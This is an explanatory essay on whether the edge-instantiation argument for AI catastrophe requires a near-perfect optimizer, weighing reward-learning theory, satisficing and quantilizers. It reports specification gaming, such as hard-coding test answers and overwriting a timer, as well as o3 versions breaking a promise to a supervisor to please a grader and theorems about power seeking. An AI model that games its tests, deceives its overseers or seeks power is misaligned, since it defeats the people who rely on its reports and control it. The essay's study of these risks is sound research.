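# Does the edge-instantiation argument for AI catastrophe need a near-perfect optimizer?

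## What edge instantiation claims, and where the strength of optimization enters

Edge instantiation is the hypothesis in AI safety research that when people state a goal imperfectly, the highest-scoring way to meet it tends to be an extreme one that nobody wanted. Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The fullest statement of it is the entry *Edge instantiation* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend). The entry treats the problem as one reason to expect disaster by default from very capable systems.

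A common objection is that extreme solutions are dangerous only if a system gets close to the extreme. Critics hold that the neural networks behind present AI do not maximize anything in that sense. Some add that engineers could build systems that stop at "good enough" or search only a little. Defenders reply either that optimization gets stronger as systems become more capable, so systems will eventually get close to the extreme, or that the argument never needed a near-perfect optimizer.

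### From a stated goal to an extreme solution

The true objective is what the designers want, and the proxy is the measurable or learned stand-in they train or tell the system to score well on.

Arbital's main example goes back to Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the problem of giving machines values. Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. The true objective was human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that we should expect the system to tile the future light cone (every region of space that anything sent from Earth could ever reach) with tiny molecular smiley faces. With an amount of matter M and an amount m in each face, the system can make M/m faces. It therefore makes the most faces when each is as small as it can be while still counting as a smile, even though size isn't part of the goal.

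Edge instantiation is a worse problem than plain ambiguity. A system that picked at random from everything that counts as a smile would sometimes produce an odd result, but according to Arbital, the highest-ranked options are systematically odd.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general mechanism in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

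The word "often" matters because omitted variables don't all go to extremes. An omitted variable does so when it competes with the score for something scarce, such as time, matter or money. Suppose a delivery firm's scheduling software scores only parcels delivered. Hours on the road and hours of rest add up to 24, so every hour of rest means fewer parcels delivered, and the best schedule has no rest. The score also omits the vans' colour, but that stays the same because repainting a van delivers no extra parcels.

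*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, examines Russell's remark and finds it "not immediately obvious". In its example, an AI can make 10 widgets by conventional production, 15 by efficient production, 30 by new methods, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, and vastly more by taking over the world. If the goal is to make as many widgets as possible, taking over the world is the best option. But if the goal is to make 15, there seems to be no reason to go beyond efficient production, and the variables left out of the goal stay roughly where they were.

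The essay then finds an extreme hiding in the modest goal. Suppose the system's penalty is the squared distance of output v from 15. In a world with random disturbances, the expected penalty is the variance of v plus (average v − 15)². Doing the job properly brings the second term to zero. What remains is the variance, and the way to shrink that further is to build spare capacity, control the suppliers and remove people who might interfere. So a maximizer, a system that picks the option it ranks highest among all those open to it, still has something to push to an extreme even when its target is ordinary. (A satisficer, which accepts any option above a set threshold, is a different design.)

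### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the path from an imperfect goal to a catastrophe has four premises:

1. The proxy omits things that matter to people.
2. The highest-scoring solutions sacrifice some of those things.
3. The system finds solutions close enough to the highest-scoring ones for the sacrifice to happen.
4. The system has the means to carry those solutions out.

The dispute over near-perfect optimizers is about the third premise. The others are still worth examining because each affects how much the argument depends on the third.

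The first premise rests on two assumptions that Arbital names. One is the orthogonality thesis, the view that a system can be highly capable while having almost any goal, so competence alone does not lead it to what people meant. The other is that human values are complex, which matters because if someone could write them down in full, the highest-scoring plan would be the one people wanted. Adding prohibitions one at a time does not obviously help. If designers foresee and forbid one perverse solution, the best remaining solution is likely to lie at another extreme, which is why Arbital describes the problem as resistant to patches.

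The second premise is close to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops tracking something valuable when people optimize it. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, explains part of this by comparison with auctions. When many bidders each make an unbiased estimate of an item's worth, the winner has probably overestimated, because bidders who overestimate tend to bid more. Similarly, the option with the highest proxy score out of a great many is probably one that the proxy overrates, and a harder search turns up more of the proxy's errors.

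*The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people tend to confuse. One is that maximizing the proxy raises the true objective by less than maximizing the true objective would, which is a tautology. The other is that, as the pressure on the proxy grows, the true objective rises more slowly and eventually falls, which need not hold for every pair of proxy and true objective. The second premise requires the true objective to fall, and a catastrophe requires it to fall very far. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a result by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that, under certain conditions, if any term is left out of a reward function, the proxy can rise while the true return drops.

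Goodhart's law also has a broader scope than edge instantiation, which is a claim only about the top of the ranking. It covers the whole process of optimizing toward the top and allows for trouble well before the optimizer gets there.

The phrase "close enough" in the third premise obscures that difference. The argument needs a near-maximizer only in the smile case. At the delivery firm, the harm starts at once, because a scheduler that gets a quarter of the way to its maximum has already taken a quarter of the drivers' rest. In the smile case, a system that knows only ordinary methods would make people happy, and the molecular faces appear only when the search reaches options far outside human experience.

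Arbital's own entry concedes that the problem is "much less severe for nonadvanced agents than advanced agents". Advanced agents, among other things, search a larger space of solutions than people do. The entry also describes a system that learns to value human smiles while it is weak, behaves well because it can't do anything else, and later gains the option of making the molecular faces. In that example, the third and fourth premises become true together, and the system's earlier good behaviour is no evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

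The entry's proposed solutions correspond fairly well to the premises. Designers could give a system goals that cover everything people value, which would remove the first premise. They could build in a preference for low impact on the world, so that the highest-scoring solutions no longer sacrifice so much. Or they could build limited optimizers, whose searches do not run to extremes at any stage. Arbital lists this last option as an open research problem. The critics are in effect claiming that ordinary training already produces limited optimizers, without anyone deliberately solving the problem.

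A thought experiment such as the molecular smiles can show that a failure is possible, because one coherent case refutes the claim that it cannot happen. Showing that the failure is likely also requires knowing how closely real systems resemble the imagined one, which the thought experiment cannot establish. Arbital calls the problem "hypothesized" and gives no probability for it.

### Four places where selection happens

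Part of the disagreement comes from the word "maximize". Selection happens at four points in the making and use of a modern AI system, and "maximize" means something different at each.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in small steps that improve its score on the training tasks. This selects a policy, the rule by which the trained network turns situations into actions. The algorithm compares settings of the weights, not plans for changing the world, and the resulting policy can score highly without aiming to do so.

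The network may also do its own selecting through internal search, in which it compares possible plans as it runs and acts on the one it ranks highest. LessWrong's entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, contrasts two ways of predicting a system. We predict a ball rolling down a complicated mountain by following the slope under it from moment to moment until it gets stuck in a pit. We predict the chess program Stockfish by assuming it will win, even though few people could name its next move. Training resembles the ball, since each step follows the local slope, while internal search, where a network has it, resembles Stockfish. Yudkowsky's picture of a system that ranks plans for the real world fits internal search most directly.

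A developer can also optimize by sampling, which means drawing many outputs from one network and keeping the one a scoring program ranks highest. This is literally maximization, but over a short list, and it works even if the network has no goal.

Finally, people choose among systems. Developers train several versions and release the one with the best test results, and buyers pick among the products on offer. This selection is slow and involves few candidates, but it repeats with every generation of models and can favour traits that nobody intended, such as a tendency to please testers.

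Arbital argues that strong optimization pressure can arise at any stage of an agent's thinking, so a single maximizing step may produce an extreme result even if every other step accepts any option that is good enough. The same applies to these four places, except that each stage can choose only from what earlier stages supply. For example, picking the best of sixteen ordinary essays still yields an ordinary essay. Because the pressure can arise in any of the four places, evidence that a network does no internal search doesn't rule it out in the other three. Powerful optimization during training also doesn't establish that the trained network ranks plans.

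### Measuring optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours higher scores. It is usually measured in one of two ways, both of which compare the result with an unselected baseline.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimization in bits. He ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst and finds the share p of them, under the baseline, that are at least as good as the one the process achieved. The optimization is then log₂(1/p) bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example with eight outcomes. If a process achieves the second best, two of the eight are at least as good, so p is one quarter and the optimization is 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits. The best of about 1,000 random draws gives roughly 10 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many draws, so random sampling quickly becomes an inefficient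 way to optimize.

The other measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which says how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each output, divide the probability that the optimized system gives it by the probability that the baseline gave it, and take the logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs that the optimized system produces. If the two systems behave identically it is zero. If the new system draws only from the top thousandth of what the baseline would have produced, each of those outputs has become 1,000 times as likely, and the divergence is log₂(1,000), again about 10 bits. Keeping the best of 1,000 draws gives slightly less, around 8.5 bits, since more than a third of the time the winner falls outside the top thousandth. (Machine learning papers often use natural logarithms, which makes the unit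 a nat, about 1.44 bits.)

A practical advantage of KL divergence is that it doesn't require ranking the outcomes first. Because it doesn't use a ranking, it also counts every change in behaviour, including changes of style that don't improve the score.

Bits of selection have their own weaknesses as a measure. The number depends on the choice of baseline, and Yudkowsky grants that nobody can calculate it exactly for the vast majority of real problems. Readers of his post objected that the measure also leaves out how the search went. One commenter pointed out that climbing the only hill in a landscape and finding the highest of many peaks can yield the same number of bits, although the second looks like the work of a much better optimizer.

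The more serious limitation for the third premise is that neither number measures the distance to the maximum. Ten bits of selection picks out the best of 1,024 options, but among 2¹⁰⁰ options it leaves 2⁹⁰ that are at least as good as the one chosen. A system can therefore be under heavy pressure and still be far from a maximizer. Whether that makes it safe depends on whether the harmful solutions start ten bits from ordinary behaviour, fifty bits from it, or only among the last few options at the top.

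## The case that trained networks do not maximize their reward

A system reaches harmful solutions only if something pushes it towards them, however far they lie from ordinary behaviour. Many arguments about AI risk rest on the assumption that reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, provides this push. On this view, the system learns to get as much reward as it can, and a clever enough system will find extreme ways to get it.

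Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejected that view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward changes a network's behaviour without becoming something the network aims for. If he is right, a badly chosen reward does not imply that the trained system will seek the extreme of that reward, and the third premise needs other support.

### How reward changes a network

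Turner's main example is an AI that learns to put trash in a bin because a person presses a button whenever it does so. Suppose it is a robot. Under policy-gradient training, the family of methods he had in mind, each round of practice goes like this:

1. The network takes in the situation s and gives every available action a probability.
2. The program draws an action a according to those probabilities, and the robot carries it out.
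3. The training program records the reward R.
4. For each of the network's weights, the program calculates which way to change it so that a becomes more likely in s.
5. It moves every weight slightly in that direction, by an amount proportional to R.

The simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE, uses the formula

Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, πθ(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to action a in situation s, ∇θ gives the direction of steepest increase, and α is the step size.

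Suppose a toy network has a single weight z and uses the bin with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), currently 20%. If it uses the bin and receives a reward of 1, the update with α = 1 raises that probability to about 36%. A reward of 2 would raise it to about 55%, and a reward of 0 would leave it at 20%.

Practical versions usually subtract the average reward from R, so an action that gets less than the average becomes less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is widely used, also limits how much one update can change the probabilities.

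In all of these methods, the training program uses the reward as a multiplier. The network doesn't normally receive the reward as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent it. On average the updates move the weights in the direction that raises expected reward, but that describes the training algorithm, not the aims of the finished network.

In Turner's summary, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but he corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't generally true of policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust the weights in whatever way makes a rewarded action more likely, including in parts of the network that had nothing to do with choosing it.

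### Why an agent trained on reward might not seek it

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and, when it can have only one, reliably prefers reward to completing the task. A trash-collecting robot of this kind would press the reward button itself and leave the trash on the floor. Because the definition is about choices, an agent can meet it without representing reward explicitly or searching for ways to get it.

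Suppose the robot works out that pressing the button would make it more likely to press the button again. According to Turner, an agent has reason to press it on that account only if it already cares about having its behaviour strengthened, and so far training has strengthened only behaviour that deals with trash.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that want high reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, then agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects all score the same in training. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals that aim to pass on as many genes as possible.

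That one counterexample refutes the rule that selecting for X always produces something that optimizes X, but it is much weaker evidence about what usually happens in neural networks. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner made the essay possible, thinks we can learn roughly nothing from analogies with evolution about how hard it is to align AI. Evolution shaped the genome, which only sets up the brain's learning process, while gradient-based training directly changes the network that acts. Pope was arguing against Yudkowsky, who often uses evolution to argue that training won't instil the intended goal, but his point also weakens Turner's use of evolution.

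Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but only if the learner covers all the possibilities. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps an estimate of how good each state is and repeatedly passes that value back to neighbouring states. A huge reward on the far side of the world eventually raises the value of every step that leads there. If such guarantees applied to people, he says, learning would force them to travel across the world for cocaine. Real agents don't meet the condition, because one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

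The essay's conclusion is milder than its title. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to care somewhat about reward, as a secondary matter, and says we can't rule out agents that care about it strongly. But he denies that such agents are the default outcome.

### Habits instead of a search

An agent that doesn't aim for reward could still push something else to an extreme. A broader version of the objection is that ordinary networks don't push anything to an extreme.

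A policy may consist of many habits, each applying in its own circumstances, such as grabbing trash when it is near the centre of view, or letting go when the hand is full and the bin is close. Such a policy can perform its task very well without ever listing plans and ranking them. For a system to choose the plan of making molecular smiles, some process has to propose that plan and some evaluator has to rank it above cheering people up, and a network made only of habits has neither.

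Pope applies this kind of reasoning to Hibbard's smile proposal. He points out that Yudkowsky's reply about molecular faces depends on a claim about where reinforcement learning leads in the limit, and he thinks that claim is false. He doubts that Hibbard's scheme would have worked, but not because he expects it to produce molecular faces.

Pope also offers several examples of things that a process has optimized heavily without giving them a matching goal. Water settles where its gravitational energy is low, but it doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower. The human visual system learns to predict what the eyes will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make the prediction easy. Language models learn to predict text, and if a prompt tells them that they can influence their own future training data, they don't simply choose the most predictable texts. (Pope later conceded that he had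 overstated the human case, since people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings.)

The language model is a better example than water, which can't plan at all. The model could describe a plan for making its data more predictable, but it doesn't pursue one. Training can still produce a habit of searching through plans, because if comparing several plans before acting earns more reward than acting at once, the updates will strengthen that habit. Long and varied tasks give training more chances to do this. Whether it has happened in a particular network is an empirical question, and researchers have looked for signs of planning inside networks.

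Any behaviour can be described as maximizing a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score), so defenders of the catastrophe argument do not escape that question by pointing out, as they sometimes do, that any sufficiently consistent agent can be described this way. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Turner gave the standard construction, which scores the history of the universe that actually happens as 1 and every other history as 0. Humanity maximizes that function by definition, and so does a rock. The description predicts behaviour only with added restrictions, which the critics dispute, for example that the function is simple, concerns outcomes in the world and stays the same from one situation to the next.

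In the same interview, Turner accepted much of the rest of the argument. He thinks that if an AI surveys the possible outcomes and picks the best by some rule, very few rules would lead it to an outcome that isn't catastrophic. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about the third premise, that training produces systems that choose in this way.

### Agents that plan

In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. These methods adjust the probability of each action without predicting its consequences, whereas a model-based agent chooses among actions by comparing their predicted consequences.

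AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing Go, chess and shogi, is an example of the second kind. It explores continuations of a game, favouring moves with a high estimated chance of winning and giving a bonus to moves it has seldom tried. The whole system ranks options by something very close to its reward, whatever its network would do alone. If a developer attached a similar planner to a language model and scored its plans with a learned reward model, Turner's argument about policy gradients would not show that the combined system is safe.

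Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, goes further and argues that Turner's claim covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. He says this class excludes people and language models, both of which he thinks optimize for reward.

His best argument is that a model-free method can produce a network that optimizes reward. Suppose a machine has two levers, and the left one pays 1 while the right one pays 0. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If someone stops the training and swaps the payouts, it keeps pulling the left lever forever. But suppose the same method trains a network that has a memory and sees its past rewards, and the payouts are swapped from time to time during training. If the payouts are swapped again after training ends, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, with no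 change to its weights. It has learned to find the reward and pursue it.

This refutes any inference from "the training method doesn't plan for reward" to "the trained network doesn't pursue reward". It doesn't settle the matter for language models, because the network with a memory receives its past rewards as an input and would do badly if it ignored them. Its only task is also to get reward, so the choice in Turner's definition, between reward without the task and the task without reward, can't arise. Gwern himself says that there is no sharp distinction, and that a model-based method can also produce an agent that doesn't optimize reward.

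The charge that Turner's argument is obsolete is more accurate about the networks than about the training algorithms. Developers still train language models with policy-gradient methods, but they now apply them to pretrained networks instead of untrained ones. Turner noted in 2022 that starting from a pretrained language model would affect his argument in ways he hadn't yet analysed.

### Language models already know about reward

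Turner returned to the subject in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), after people kept asking him whether frequent cheating by language models had proved him wrong. He published the essay on his website and, by 20 December 2025, on two alignment forums.

Turner blames the confusion on the phrase "reward hacking", which Amodei and colleagues defined in 2016 broadly enough to cover two kinds of behaviour. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce outputs that score well, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. Turner says that nearly everything people have observed is specification gaming, and he cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* experiment,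 in which Claude almost never altered its own reward function. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models and found that specification gaming was 32% to 170% more frequent after reinforcement learning.

The line between reward tampering and specification gaming isn't always clear. One commenter on the essay described an AI that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. The commenter thought this looked like reward tampering. Another reader replied that the timer was an input to the reward function, much like a camera, which would make it specification gaming. The classification depends on where one draws the edge of the reward function, and it doesn't affect how well the program runs.

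Turner does withdraw his 2022 argument that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started seeking it early in training. He had reasoned that an untrained agent knows nothing about reward, so training would have no reward-seeking to strengthen. That seemed right for a robot trained from scratch, and it seems to fit people, who come to care about friends and hobbies long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what a grader will check, and answers written that way score well, the updates can strengthen that reasoning along with the answers.

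He gives two other reasons for thinking reward optimization is more likely than he thought in 2022. Training text contains the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward, and a model that classifies itself as a clever AI may behave like the stereotype. He also now thinks it would be fairly easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He says a credible published result would prove him wrong if it showed a system choosing more reward over completing the task when it can't have both, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself,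 for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A stricter version of the prediction excludes behaviour that comes from the model imitating what it has read about misaligned AI.

These conditions are stricter than the 2022 definition, which required only a reliable preference for reward over the task. A model that consistently gave up the task to please its grader, but never interfered with the grading, might fit that definition but would not count against the prediction. Turner acknowledges that there is no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering. Different motives can produce the same behaviour, and a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may only be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

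### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way around that problem is to change a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Two copies of each version were trained on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse.

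They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs in order to finish. In a late version of the model, the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. In an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A similar trend appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's average tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Its preferences between pairs of other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later versions were simply quicker to follow whatever the documents told them.

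The result counts against the simplest version of the habits picture, in which reward leaves the network with only task-specific routines. By the end of training, these models were using their beliefs about the grader to decide what to do. That doesn't make them reward optimizers in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the experiment didn't require any tampering.

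The study came closest to Turner's choice when the grader rewarded honesty. In that condition, the late model kept its promise at the expense of the task 91% of the time. But a model might keep a promise for other reasons, and the researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in both conditions. The effect also varied between models. After other researchers had trained models to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

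### What follows if a network does not seek reward

Even if Turner is right that the robot has no interest in its button, it may still have a goal. In his 2022 essay, he expects that before an agent could come to optimize reward, it would come to optimize "some aspect of a historical correlate of reward", such as getting trash put away. He argues that an intelligent agent would therefore leave the button alone, because it would foresee that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that no longer puts trash away.

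An agent that reasons like this predicts what its plans will lead to and compares them by how much trash ends up in the bin. That is internal search in the service of a goal, which a network need not have under the habits picture. Turner's explanation and the habits picture could apply to different networks, or to one network in different situations, but they can't both explain the same decision. In a footnote to the essay, Pope says that such an AI would probably seek control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. He classes this as seeking power rather than reward.

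The edge-instantiation argument works equally well with either goal. "Trash put away" is also a proxy, and the highest-scoring plan for it might involve manufacturing trash to put away. But Turner's argument means that defenders of the edge-instantiation argument can no longer use the reward function to predict which proxy the system will pursue.

Turner's own description of present models leaves this possibility open. In a forum comment posted as TurnTrout, he granted that a model caught gaming its tests is optimizing for passing the tests, though not for reward in the sense he had in mind. One respondent to the 2025 essay thinks that models such as o3 have something like a wish to solve the task, that they sometimes do strange new things that training never rewarded, and that "the task" as they understand it is closer to the reward than to what people intended. The respondent expects that,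 if this trend continues, it will make reinforcement learning unsafe for reasons similar to those that apply to pure reward optimizers.

Another commenter asked what people should do differently if an AI optimizes for passing tests rather than for reward. One answer was that if an AI did optimize for reward, people should worry more about protecting the reward function from tampering and less about which goal the system had learned. This distinction matters to engineers choosing safeguards, but it doesn't affect whether a system goes to extremes.

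Turner's argument also does not apply to developers' selection of the best-scoring samples and training runs. The post *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts his two main claims as true and important, and its title identifies capabilities researchers as the ones who optimize reward.

A system that optimizes for reward also need not maximize it. A robot that always prefers its reward button to the trash might press it a few times a day and seek no more reward, which would make it useless but not dangerous. Evidence that models increasingly follow their graders, such as the o3 result, therefore doesn't show that they come close to maximizing anything.

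Yudkowsky uses ice cream to illustrate how hard it is to guess where a learned goal will lead. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet they love ice cream, which is about 20% sugar and 10% fat. They mostly prefer it to an equal mixture of honey and animal fat, which is about 41% sugar and 50% fat, although our ancestors had both of those ingredients and never ate frozen desserts like ice cream. People's learned taste for sugar and fat peaks at a moderate amount of each, rather than driving them towards as much of both as possible.

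## Whether satisficing or limited search avoids extreme solutions

Engineers might hope to avoid extreme solutions by building a machine that accepts the first plan that is good enough, or that considers only a handful of plans before choosing. Most plans people would think of for filling a bucket or making someone smile are ordinary, so such a machine should usually settle on an ordinary one, even if its goal leaves out much of what people value.

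The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for the way people choose when they lack the time and knowledge to find the best option. They decide what would be good enough, look through the options one at a time, and take the first that meets that standard.

In discussions of AI, "satisficing" refers to three designs that behave quite differently. One caps the score, so that doing more than the task requires adds nothing to it. Another lets the agent accept any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. The third has the agent choose at random among the plans that pass.

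### A capped score

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates a capped score with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Its program spends some time looking through possible actions, predicts the expected score of each and picks one with a high expected score.

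Pouring four buckets and stopping might give a 0.999 chance of a full cauldron. Pouring more, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim, might give 0.9999. The expected score here equals the probability of success, so flooding the workshop scores 0.0009 higher.

Mickey could subtract 0.001 points from the broom's score for every extra bucket, which would outweigh a gain of 0.0009. But like other patches, this penalty would rule out only one extreme. The broom could look for ways to bring in water without buckets or, if Mickey limited how much it may carry, build other brooms to carry the rest.

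In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar reply to the idea of asking an AI for a fixed number of paperclips. An AI that has to make exactly a million can never be completely certain that it has, since it may have miscounted. It can therefore keep using resources to inspect and recount them, with no natural stopping point.

The broom's program aims for the highest expected score, so these examples don't answer critics who deny that trained networks maximize anything. But the broom need not be a perfect maximizer. Argmax is the operation that returns the highest-scoring option, and Soares calls the broom's method "sorta-argmax" because it has no time to evaluate every action. To flood the workshop, the broom only has to consider pouring more water and calculate that doing so raises its expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999.

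A broom that rounded its estimates to the nearest percent would rate both plans at 100% and have no reason to prefer the flood. It would need some other way to choose between them, as would an agent that accepts any plan above a threshold.

### A threshold for the expected score

Suppose an agent accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. Both the four buckets and the flood qualify. This rule improves on the broom's because it doesn't favour the flood, but the agent could still choose the flood if it finds that plan before any other acceptable one.

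Whether satisficing or limited search avoids extreme solutions may depend on a part of the agent that nobody thought of as having a goal, such as the part that proposes plans. Suppose an agent is filling a container, and this part tries the shortest programs first to save memory. "Keep pouring" is shorter than "pour, check the level, and stop at the brim", so the agent first considers the plan that causes a flood, and accepts it. Soares warns that subprocesses of this kind may optimize something like memory use without limit. Bostrom adds that maximizing the probability of success is an obvious plan to consider. An agent that considered it first would accept it and stop searching.

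Building a maximizer may also count as good enough. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces work by Jessica Taylor, describes this as an obvious objection to satisficing, because maximizing can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. The underlying problem is reflective stability. A design is reflectively stable if an agent with that design would keep it when able to rewrite itself or build successors. A satisficer is as willing to build a maximizer as to build another satisficer.

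How serious this is depends on what the agent can build. A weak agent is unlikely to think of designing a powerful new AI, let alone succeed at it. But adding a maximizing step to a program is trivial, since taking the top item in a sorted list is no harder than taking a random item from the upper part. Most such steps are harmless because they choose from short lists of ordinary options, but a threshold gives the agent no reason to avoid the dangerous ones.

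### A random choice among acceptable plans

If the agent considers every acceptable plan and picks one at random, its chance of picking a bad plan depends on what fraction of the acceptable plans are bad, not on the order in which it considers them.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a robot whose reward sensor gives inflated readings in some places, such as the shower. The robot finds the places with high readings and picks one at random. If the readings are inflated in 10 of 1,000 such places, it avoids those 10 places 99% of the time. If nearly all the high readings are inflated, choosing at random hardly helps.

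In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give a reason to expect that many acceptable plans involve gaining power, in the sense of keeping many options open. They use a version of the video game Pac-Man with only three endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives and eats a cherry, or he survives and eats an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so a maximizer survives in four of the six cases.

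A satisficer could instead accept any ending worth at least 5 and pick among those at random. In four of the arrangements, death and one fruit are acceptable, so Pac-Man has an even chance of surviving. In the other two, only the two fruits are acceptable, so he always survives. Averaged over the six arrangements, he survives two-thirds of the time, as often as with the maximizer.

Turner and Tadepalli trace this to a property they call retargetability. For each arrangement of values that leads the agent to death, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives two arrangements that lead it to survive. More generally, if every goal that leads an agent into one set of outcomes corresponds to n different goals that lead it into another set, then at least n times as many goals favour the second set. The theorem doesn't require the agent to choose the best option, and Turner has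 applied the same reasoning to satisficers. He thinks agents that choose by expected score are dangerous mainly because changing their goal easily redirects them and most of the outcomes they could aim for require power, rather than because they maximize too hard.

This would strongly support the claim that the catastrophe argument never needed a near-perfect optimizer, but the theorem counts every rearrangement of a goal equally, and people don't choose goals by shuffling values. Pac-Man also takes nothing from anyone by staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli say the further step to capable systems that take power from people is speculation, and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how much such theorems reveal about existential risk.

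The result also depends on whether the agent chooses among sequences of actions or among outcomes. A Pac-Man who moves at random soon runs into a ghost. If he instead picks a random ending from the whole game and plans how to reach it, he usually has to survive the first level, because most endings come after it. A system that picks from ordinary sequences of actions is therefore much less likely to seek power than one that picks an outcome and plans how to reach it. An agent that only imitates people can't be retargeted by changing a score, because the score doesn't affect what it does.

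### The quantilizer bound

Taylor's proposed quantilizer starts from a trusted source of plans, such as the things a person might do in its place, weighted by how likely the person is to do each. It ranks these plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their weights.

The top fraction contains a share q of the original probability. For the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the quantilizer has to divide each of them by q. So no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

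Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Here D(a) is the probability of plan a under the trusted source and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer.

Suppose one in a million of the plans the source would produce is ruinous. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then picks a ruinous plan at most once in 10,000 choices. With q = 0.000001, the bound reaches 1 and gives no protection. Measured in bits, it takes about 20 bits of selection to single out the ruinous plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 applies about 6.6 bits, which leaves a safety margin of about 13.3.

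The bound is reached only when every ruinous plan ranks in the top fraction, but designers should plan for that case if edge instantiation is real. The bound holds however bad the proxy is, and it also applies to expected harm. MIRI gives Taylor's result that relying on a quantilizer with q = 0.1 leads to at most 10 times the expected harm of relying on the trusted source, and at most 100 times with q = 0.01.

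Quantilizers also do better on reflective stability. People rarely respond to an everyday task by building a powerful maximizer, so a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour will rarely do so either, even if that plan has the highest expected score.

All of this depends on the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody has checked any particular apple. But it also raises the questions of where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. Lowering q seems to improve performance, which tempts people to keep lowering it until the system fails, possibly without warning.

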